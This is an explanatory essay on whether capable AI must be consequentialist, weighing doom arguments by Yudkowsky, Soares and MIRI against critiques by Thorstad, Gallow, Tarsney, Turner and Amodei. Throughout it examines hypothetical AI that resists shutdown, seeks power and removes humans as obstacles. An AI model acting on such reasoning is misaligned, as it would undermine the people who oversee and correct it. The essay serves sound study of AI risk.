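# Must capable AI be consequentialist? The premise behind confident predictions of AI doom

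## What is the doom argument, and what is it accused of?

Artificial superintelligence usually means AI that substantially outperforms humans at everything, from science to military strategy. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, disagree about what would happen if a company built it. Some expect it to kill everyone. The best known of these are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and Nate Soares, its president. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence using something like today's methods.

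Many people take the danger seriously but are much less sure. In a 2025 journal article, Émile P. Torres puts Yudkowsky's probability of annihilation at above 95%. Torres also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates about a 1-in-10 chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The dispute here is only about the confident end of that range. A *high-confidence doom argument* is an argument that advanced AI built by anything like present methods will almost certainly kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics accuse its defenders of *overclaiming*, or asserting a conclusion with more confidence than the premises they defend support.

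### The vocabulary

*Consequentialist cognition* means choosing actions because of the outcomes they are likely to bring about. The definition comes from the entry of the same name on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The entry's example is that people go to the airport so that they will later be in Oxford, not because they like airports.

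The system predicts the result of each available action, ranks those results by preference, and takes the action whose predicted result ranks highest. Predictions are usually uncertain, so the system needs a number for how good each outcome is, not just a ranking. If U(o) is that number for outcome o, and P(o | a) is the estimated probability that action a leads to o, the system picks the action with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes.

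A chess program that searches many moves ahead chooses moves by their predicted consequences within the game. Humans reason this way across domains. They can choose a chess move to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a car, and drive the car to the supermarket for milk. According to Arbital, an AI that could link domains in the same way would start to be a consequentialist about the real world.

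Consequentialist cognition means selecting actions for their outcomes, which can be anything, including checkmate or a very large number of paperclips. It differs from moral consequentialism, the ethical view that the right acts are those with the best results. A chess engine, for example, does a lot of consequentialist cognition without having any ethics. Writers in this debate also use "consequentialist" in several senses, from a description of the task to a description of what the system wants.

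Two more terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that certain subgoals, such as gaining power and avoiding shutdown, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom's 2012 statement of this thesis, quoted in full in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), adds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these subgoals because they are so widely useful.

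### The argument in five steps

No single text is the official version. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that they could find "no standard argument to respond to" and settled on the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case. MIRI's *The Problem*, which the institute posted in February 2025, goes through the case more methodically. The argument that emerges runs roughly like this:

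1. Companies will build AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking.
2. That AI will be consequentialist. It will choose its actions for the outcomes it predicts, and keep steering toward those outcomes when something gets in the way.
3. Its goals will not be ours.
4. Power serves nearly any goal, including nearly all the goals that people would not want an AI to have.
5. The AI will be able to take power from humanity.

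Therefore it will take power, and humanity will die or permanently lose control of its future.

MIRI supports step one by pointing to machines that passed human level and kept improving. The program AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from scratch and within three days played better than any human. MIRI also expects AI to speed up AI development.

On step two, MIRI claims that solving problems over a long time horizon "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". MIRI uses this term to mean only that the AI persistently changes the world in ways that yield a particular long-term outcome, with or without human-like desires or emotions.

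Step three draws on orthogonality, the idea that a very intelligent system need not have good goals, but most of its support comes from how developers make AI. They train a neural network rather than writing its goals by hand. Training acts on the network's behavior, and MIRI argues that developers have no reliable way to give the network a chosen goal or to check that it has that goal. The analogy is to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food and eventually invented junk food.

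Step four is instrumental convergence. MIRI's illustration is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. So is a person who tries to change the AI's goal or switch it off, because either would make the ball less likely to reach the top. In this picture, the AI only has to be capable and goal-oriented to treat people as obstacles, and it doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation.

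Step one is such a strong claim that step five follows fairly directly from it. An AI that surpasses people in economic, scientific and military ability has an obvious advantage in a conflict with them.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive policy response soon. The book's thesis is also conditional. Reviewers at the law and security site Lawfare observed that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on when superintelligence might arrive, but the two are confident about what follows once someone builds it. They want governments to act on this. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares argued for an international ban on research toward superintelligence.

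*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argues that critics who call the book overconfident misread it. On its reading, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. That may be a fair description of what the chapters set out to show, but it is a weak defence, because the claim that everyone will die needs at least as much support as the claim that everyone will very probably die.

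### The charge and the reply

Critics usually direct the charge of overclaiming at step four. Hardly anyone doubts the weak thesis that power is useful for many goals. The doom argument needs a strong thesis, that capable AI will actually seize enough power to destroy humanity. Critics say that defenders argue for the weak thesis and then assume the strong one.

The philosopher Thorstad has developed the academic version of this complaint. He says the doom argument depends on the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to such an extreme that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He examines a leading informal defence of this claim and a leading mathematical one, and finds that neither proves it, though he does not show that it is false.

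He is responding to an argument by Joe Carlsmith, not to Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith lists six premises about the period up to 2070, including that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. That is a much weaker claim than that the first superintelligence will almost certainly do so. If usefulness alone cannot support Carlsmith's argument, it is even less able to support a forecast of near-certain doom. But Yudkowsky and Soares may not rely on usefulness alone.

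The reply is that the prediction depends on step two, and that instrumental convergence by itself was never a forecast. The reference article *Instrumental convergence*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes it as a logical property of the space of possible agents, and denies that it predicts what will happen in any particular research lab. An AI could recognize that power would be useful and do nothing about it, as most people do every day. But if an AI selects its actions by their outcomes, an action's usefulness is its reason to take it. On this reading, step four can be as weak as the critics say, and step two still turns it into a prediction.

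That yields high confidence only if step two is something like the *consequentialism premise*, the claim that competent general cognition is necessarily consequentialist. A guess about which designs companies prefer would not be enough. If the premise is true, developers can't avoid the danger by building an equally capable AI that works some other way.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to saying this in some texts than in others. Soares's 2023 post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* discusses AI that succeeds at tasks requiring many dependent steps and recovery from surprises. He writes that to imagine such success without the AI also coming to have more wants, in a behavioural sense of "want", is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". MIRI's version is that goal-orientation "seems very close to necessary" for superintelligence. The book's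 online supplement makes a milder claim still. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI without much tenacity might possibly cure Alzheimer's disease, but they are "quite skeptical" that a mind could match humanity's large-scale achievements without some tenacity. A strong suspicion gives a 90% forecast much weaker support than a contradiction would.

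### Amodei's "hidden assumption"

The disagreement became public again in January 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, but the warnings include a direct attack on the doom argument.

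In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says there is a very strong chance that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields will arrive within a few years. He describes millions of copies of it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. So he largely accepts steps one and five of the pessimists' argument, but he has doubts about whether the AI would choose to take over.

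He sums up the pessimists' reasoning as follows. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different environments, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them. The model generalises the lesson, and ends up either with an inherent tendency to seek power or with a way of reasoning about each task that leads it to power as a means. It then treats the real world as one more task. (This is not quite MIRI's argument. In MIRI's version a capable, goal-oriented AI can work out that power is useful, whether or not training ever taught it to seek power.)

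Amodei objects that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof, and that the argument "masks many hidden assumptions". One of the most important, he says, is that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner". In response, he cites observations by Anthropic's researchers that models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the human writing that developers first train them on, and that later training seems to select among these personas more than it fixes the model on a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone.

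He still calls misalignment a real risk, though he rejects the view that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. Models behave in strange ways for many reasons, and some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive. He suggests that a model might even have a power-hungry personality, with no consequentialist reasoning behind it.

Amodei names no opponents, and the people who recognised themselves in his description disagreed about what was wrong with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, called it a straw man and denied that the forecast needs consequentialism. He wrote that a system that followed virtue ethics would also conclude that it is good to grow more powerful, and so would a rule-following one, within the limits of its rules. That last qualification is a large concession, because power that an AI seeks within its rules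 need not be power over humanity.

A commenter on the same post defended Amodei against the charge of making a straw man, but faulted him for treating consequentialist pursuit of goals as a hidden assumption when, in the commenter's view, it is "a carefully argued conclusion". The commenter also quoted Yudkowsky's response to the word "monomaniacally", which was that the number of things a superintelligence wants makes no difference, and that pessimists talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because the mechanics are easier to explain that way. If Yudkowsky is right about that, Amodei's objection to the "single, narrow goal" fails, but his objection to the "clean, consequentialist manner" remains.

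So one defender of the pessimists says that the doom argument doesn't need the premise, and another says that the pessimists have argued for it at length. Calling step two the *real* premise means taking a side in this disagreement. Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had already made goal-orientation a separate step, before catastrophic instrumental convergence, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. As the title indicates, he supplied much of the structure himself.

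Yudkowsky has asked people not to make this kind of choice on his behalf. In September 2021 he debated the difficulty of alignment with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and that November he added a note to the transcript. He asked readers not to summarise the exchange with phrases like "Eliezer's MAIN idea is that", and to write "Eliezer replied that" instead, because what he argues depends on where the other person gets stuck. People used to get stuck on the orthogonality thesis, on instrumental convergence and on whether superintelligence was possible, but by 2021 most of the people he was arguing with were stuck on other points. "The real premise" is therefore a reconstruction by other people. This may also explain why critics find so much about instrumental convergence in the older writing, because it was one of the things that readers then doubted.

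## Why does instrumental convergence need a premise about how AI chooses?

In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues from what would be useful to agents to what they will probably do, and he connects the two with the word "implying". Much of the recent philosophical criticism is about whether the first implies the second.

Thorstad gives the two halves separate names, and a third name to the extreme version that he says the doom argument depends on:

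1. *Goal Realization*: several things, power among them, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: those agents would be likely to go so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

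Few people dispute Goal Realization, although Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning first requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Goal Pursuit is harder to defend, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, a defender needs a premise about what else the agent cares about and how much of it the agent would give up for power.

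Drawbacks, like scruples, can keep an agent from pursuing something that would help it achieve its ends. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one. He values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Some people have told Gallow that such drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are already assuming something about what the superintelligence wants.

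Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how far an agent will go to pursue its goals. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad says this is not only because they expect to fail, but also because most people find world domination unappealing. An agent that would disempower humanity has to be very different from them in one of two ways. It might give human disempowerment far less negative weight than it should, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might value another goal so much that achieving it would outweigh the loss, which he calls *rapid swamping*. Misalignment alone doesn't guarantee either, since an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned.

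Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme. As one illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a system with real power would act, but it counts against the old idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to see what is wrong with the plan.

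Many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that AI is well modelled as having goals and optimising for them, often by maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted score described earlier. Thorstad remarks that this may not be obvious, but he doesn't pursue the challenge. He therefore grants the pessimists much of step two and still finds a gap in it. An agent could choose every action by its outcomes and not rob the bank, because the outcomes it values include ones in which nobody gets robbed.

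### Agents with random goals

A pessimist can answer that we shouldn't expect an AI to share Thorstad's scruples. If the orthogonality thesis is right and developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, perhaps we should treat those goals as a random draw. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow works out what would follow if they were literally random.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A function scores each way the world could turn out by how well it satisfies Sia's desires, and Gallow puts a probability distribution over all such functions. He gives every world the same expected score, makes the probabilities symmetric around that score, and treats each world's score as independent of the others. He then gives Sia a decision, assumes Sia is perfectly rational, and asks which acts its desires are likely to favour.

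In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to make either act the more rational one, whatever the acts are. If one act is acquiring a large amount of computing power and the other is gardening, Sia is as likely to garden as to acquire the computing power.

With three or more acts to choose from, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In an act's expected utility, each D(W) is weighted by the probability of W if Sia does that act. If the values of D(W) follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is σ multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. For an act that is certain to produce one particular world, that is σ. For an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds, it is σ/2, because good and bad results tend to average out. An act whose expected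 utility has a larger standard deviation more often has the highest expected utility (and more often the lowest), so Sia chooses it more often. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the probabilities of Sia choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of decisions. One is towards choices that leave it with more options later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose from four other prizes tomorrow. Sia is equally likely to prefer any of the five, so today's prize is its favourite only a fifth of the time, and it will probably wait. The other bias is towards keeping its present desires, roughly because if they changed, it would later make choices that the present Sia might not like. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent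 can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, which make up most of Bostrom's list. A preference for having more choices also differs from a preference for safety or power. In one of his cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably play. A future without people might give Sia more choices, because people could threaten its existence, or fewer, because agents tend to force decisions on one another.

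Gallow also warns against concluding that an outcome is likely because it is more likely than another. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to choose either. Some defenders of convergence accept a version of this point. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goals are, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive without assuming any distribution over goals. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its magnitude isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

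Gallow's odds assume that an intelligent system must have desires, and that these will be random unless someone designs them carefully. He grants both assumptions for the sake of argument but thinks it reasonable to doubt them. If training an AI for a task makes it likely to want to do that task, his figures no longer apply to it, and the true odds could be higher or lower.

### A default tendency towards power

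The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. His *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the paper with the three claims. Tarsney thinks the critics overlook something true, and he tries to state it precisely.

In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Like Gallow, he gives the agent random goals, but he assumes less about how they are drawn. No outcome is favored in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If the agent must choose between two positions, and the first lets it do everything the second does and more, it is more than 50% likely to choose the first. If the first position expands its abilities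 in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to reach it.

Survival is roughly a special case. A living agent can usually produce much the same results as its own death by doing nothing, and it also has choices that a dead agent lacks. Free information is another special case, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power fit the stronger result to the extent that they help with any goal, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealising.

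Real options can rarely be ranked so simply, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up. With four outcomes, suppose one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first position, because it is then certain to be happy, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that loves one outcome and finds the others worthless prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices, so predicting them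 requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

Tarsney also observes, in the pessimists' favour, that the problem mostly goes away for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless seeking it meant giving up a great deal or they already expected to do very well without it. If AI is one powerful actor among many, as the most powerful people are now, convergence may predict relatively little about what it does. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a superintelligence that could beat everyone else combined, and Tarsney expects convergence to be most informative in that case.

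He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he says it is not at all obvious that a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent in the relevant sense. He expects agents mainly because people will choose to build them. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Power in his sense also need not come at anyone else's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings the others suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Seeking power threatens others when agents want different things and won't defer.

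Tarsney also considers an agent that is averse to power-seeking as such. Because such an agent is possible, we can't claim that an agent will *certainly* seek power. He suspects we can still claim that agents are more likely than not to choose power, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. This is reasonable under complete ignorance, but harder to apply when a company deliberately trains its models to avoid seizing power, whether or not that training works.

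Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is surely right, and it is a good reply to anyone reassured by the lack of a proof, but it gives much less support to a forecast above 90%.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Pessimists who want something more rigorous than Bostrom's prose often turn to mathematical results by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his collaborators. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning in which an agent moves between states and each state gives it some reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal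 to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries.

Here, "most" means most of the versions of a reward function that result from shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle forever in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore stays on in the other four. If staying on offered more options, there would be more ways for the highest reward to lie somewhere other than shutdown.

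The lean can be very strong. In one toy environment, the earlier theorem guaranteed that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises that guarantee to three-quarters. Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

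The decision-maker in these theorems finds the best available policy and follows it. Its preferences are about which states it visits, and nothing in its makeup stops it from taking a route that scores well. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents". That may be a sensible modelling choice, but it makes the agent consequentialist by definition. The theorems can therefore show what follows from choosing actions by their results, but not that capable AI must choose that way. Turner's later work relaxes the requirement of perfect optimality and also covers agents that settle for any outcome that is good enough, but those agents still choose by comparing outcomes.

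Thorstad has three objections to using the theorems to argue for catastrophe. The first is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the doom argument depends on the AI taking power from people. Turner and his colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent that wants to save the whales would also prefer not to be shut down, and would count as seeking power by their definition.

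The second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a huge network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. Each state is some harmless activity inside the machine, such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same counting most reward functions send the agent there. If AI would behave this way, giving it a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown has the same weakness. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

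His third objection is to the shuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, and it isn't any more likely to act on a rearrangement of them just because most rearrangements would be worse. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would be a robber if those numbers were swapped, but it isn't just luck that they aren't. The many other crimes he could commit against her add greatly to the number of shuffles that favour crime, but they don't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

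This is a good objection to reading the theorems as predictions, but it doesn't show that AI will have values like Thorstad's, which his upbringing helped shape. If training gives developers very little control over an AI's values, the shuffled versions might fairly represent the values it could end up with. Turner's model doesn't include a training process, so it can't establish how much control developers have.

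### Danger without a mind

Some pessimists think it is a mistake to focus on agents. They believe the danger comes from what it takes to succeed at something very hard, and they try to argue this without making any claims about minds.

In the 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested imagining an AI that wants paperclips as a broken time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no beliefs, desires or plans. If the output that leads to the most paperclips is a design for tiny machines that kill the programmers, it emits that design. Yudkowsky's point was that this connection between killing the programmers and having more paperclips is a fact about the world, and would be true even if no paperclip maximiser ever existed. In the same debate he compared a planner that isn't consequentialist to "nonwet water".

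He also hoped that the time machine would break a habit. People who imagine a superintelligent villain tend to make it conveniently stupid, as a novelist might. He didn't think a real AI would be as powerful as the machine, which could output the winning numbers of a truly random lottery when no superintelligence could work them out. But he argued that if a human can see a way to get more paperclips, a superintelligence won't miss it.

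Bensinger made a related argument in April 2023, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious project, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger claims that carrying out the plan would, with very high probability, kill everyone.

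Bensinger gives three reasons. A project that hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Plans are more likely to succeed if they also gather resources and remove threats. People are both a resource and a threat, because their bodies, food, water and air can be used and they might build a rival AI. So he says the danger is "in the task itself". He allows that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

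In both arguments, an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, but both still rely on a rule for choosing. The time machine has no mind, but its rule is to emit whichever possible output yields the most paperclips. With a different rule, such as yielding more paperclips without killing anyone, it would emit something else. Bensinger's random draw is also a rule, and he next argues that it resembles real AI. He says that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. That is a separate premise about how AI will choose, and someone could reject it while accepting everything he says about the plans.

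In January 2026 Turner, whose power-seeking theorems are the best known, published a reply to this line of thought. He now argued that nobody can predict danger from the space of plans alone. He distinguishes two claims that pessimists conflate. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*, while *success-conditioned convergence*, as he calls it, is the claim that most *plans* that achieve some hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger describes his argument in terms of instrumental convergence, but it is of the second kind.

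Turner argues that both claims need an assumption about what he calls AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. The term covers goals, habits of thought and search methods, and doesn't imply human feelings. A claim about what most goals favour must assume something about how an AI turns a goal into an action. A claim about most successful plans needs a distribution over those plans, and an AI that is averse to lying will have a different distribution from one that hates people. Weighting plans by length doesn't avoid this, because it also assumes something about which plans the AI will come up with.

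He agrees that reality limits what any planner can do. If a one-way door closes behind anyone who enters the apple room, nobody can also get to the bananas in time, whatever they want. Reality also determines the *alignment tax*, or how much an AI lowers its chance of success by sticking to safe plans. If no safe plan would work, the task itself is dangerous, and any AI that succeeds at it does harm. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the AI chooses. Most cases lie in between, and there the outcome depends on whether the AI is willing to accept a lower chance of success, which is a fact about the AI and not about the world.

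### Counting plans and screening them

A commenter on Turner's essay accepted that the AI's design matters in principle but doubted that this settled much. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the gas on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door fast enough could do it in principle. But "almost no arrangements are like that" is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person fails. Perhaps "most successful plans kill everyone" is an equally good first explanation of why an ambitious AI project would end badly.

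The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown that the two cases differ, not that they are alike. Turner answered that how much the AI's psychology matters depends on the task and its alignment tax.

The analogy is doubtful, though, because a person closing a door isn't trying to sort the gas and has no information about where the particles are, while AI developers do try to influence which plans their models choose and get feedback on the results. But this difference doesn't show that developers sort plans well enough. MIRI's argument that developers can't reliably give a network a chosen goal is, in effect, an argument that they don't.

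The chance of harm depends on both the available plans and how the AI chooses among them, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 1,000 plans would achieve some ambitious goal, and 950 of them would do terrible harm. An AI that picks one at random does harm 95% of the time. If the AI first screens out 99% of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones, an average of 9.5 harmful plans and 50 harmless ones remain. A random pick from those does harm about 16% of the time. The table gives the chance of a harmful pick for other mixtures of plans and other screens.

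| Harmful plans per 1,000 | No screen | Screen removes 90% | Screen removes 99% | Screen removes 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 950 | 95% | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The bottom row supports Bensinger's case most strongly. If only one successful plan in a thousand is harmless, even a screen that catches 99% of the harmful plans leaves a 91% chance of disaster. But if 950 of the thousand are harmful, the same screen cuts the chance of disaster from 95% to about 16%. That is still an appalling risk to take with everyone's lives, but it is far below 90%. Nobody knows which row describes a real project, or how good an AI's screen would be.

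The random pick at the end is also unrealistic. A capable AI would look for the best plan by its own standards, so the 16% could be far too low or far too high. If the AI cares only about success, and plans that seize resources and remove threats succeed more often, it will tend to choose a harmful plan that got past the screen, and only one has to score highest. But if its standards count harm to people heavily against a plan, a harmful plan that got through would usually lose to a harmless one.

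Turner allows that a weaker conjecture than the one he attacks might be true: optimising a system hard for success might, by default, produce a system that chooses dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This is much closer to what the doom argument needs, but it is a claim about what training produces, so counting plans cannot establish it.

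## What does it mean to call cognition consequentialist?

Turner's weaker conjecture is about what training produces, so to test it we need to know what to look for in a trained system. The word "consequentialist" is too ambiguous for this, because people in this debate use it in at least five senses. These run roughly from weak to strong, and a system can fit one without fitting the next.

The same example can illustrate all five. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its code, tests and servers, and asks it to finish a program and release it to customers. Partway through, someone at the company tells the agent to stop.

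### The work and the conduct

On the *task reading*, "consequentialist" describes the work, because people judge a plan by where it leads. The clearest source is the September 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo pointed out that the visual part of the brain recognises objects without pursuing any outcome, and asked why a planning system couldn't choose its plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky replied with his remark about "nonwet water" and said that the work is consequentialist, not the system that does it. A plan is a path through time to some destination, even if his mindless time machine produced it. He added that someone who asks for plans that don't lead to high-scoring outcomes might as well lie on the ground and twitch, because preferring any result to random twitching already means ranking outcomes.

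Soares, who moderated the debate, wrote in his notes that the consequentialism is "in the plan, not the cognition". His example is a startup plan that makes whoever follows it rich almost every time, whatever the competition does. Such a plan has to include ways to notice problems and correct for them. He compared it to a laser that can refocus in fog and get around mirrors to hit a distant target. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the laser, so people who want a powerful AI they can switch off are asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except being shut down.

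On the task reading, calling the software example consequentialist means only that the job is done when customers have a working program. The "agent" could be a script that runs the release commands in a fixed order and halts if a server is down. Someone can stop it by closing the window. The task is still consequentialist because it is defined by its outcome, but the script doesn't steer toward that outcome.

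The task reading fits easy jobs as well as hard ones, so it can't show which jobs are dangerous. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised dialogue, relies on something close to this reading. It makes much the same argument as Bensinger, but about plans to cure cancer, and applies it even to an AI that only answers questions. In the comments, Ngo kept the argument's structure but replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to grant it for the galaxy, so he wanted to know why it should hold for curing cancer.

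On the *behaviour reading*, a system is consequentialist if it keeps reaching the same outcome despite obstacles. Yudkowsky gave Ngo the example of a human who gets food in one environment and then gets food again in a different one.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about standard takeover stories, gives a more careful account. Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it, and the experimenter then puts it six steps away. If the rat takes three steps and paws the air, it was only repeating a movement. If it walks all six and presses the lever, we predict its behaviour better by saying that it has a goal. The essay splits goal-directedness into two properties. *Internal coherence* means that the parts of the system push towards one end, and *behavioural flexibility* means that the system can get around obstacles. A cactus has the first without much of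 the second, because its spines serve to keep animals off but it grows them even in a greenhouse, where there are no animals to deter. The essay argues that future AI will probably have both properties, because people are training for both.

A software agent like this keeps going where the script would halt. If a code library has disappeared, it finds a substitute, and if one server is down, it uses another. An observer can't tell from this behavior what the agent will do when someone says "stop", because agents that pursue different outcomes could handle the missing library in the same way. For an agent that reliably ships the program, the order is one more obstacle, but for one that reliably gives the company what it currently wants, the order changes which outcome to pursue.

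### Search inside the system

On the *mechanism reading*, cognition is consequentialist if it works by searching over actions and scoring their predicted results. This is Arbital's definition, in which the system takes the action a with the highest expected score, the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over possible outcomes o.

Suppose the software agent gives a working release a score of 10, a broken release −20 and no release 0. It predicts a 70% chance that the program will work if released now, which gives an expected score of 7 − 6 = 1. Running more tests first would raise the chance to 95% and the expected score to 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the agent runs the tests.

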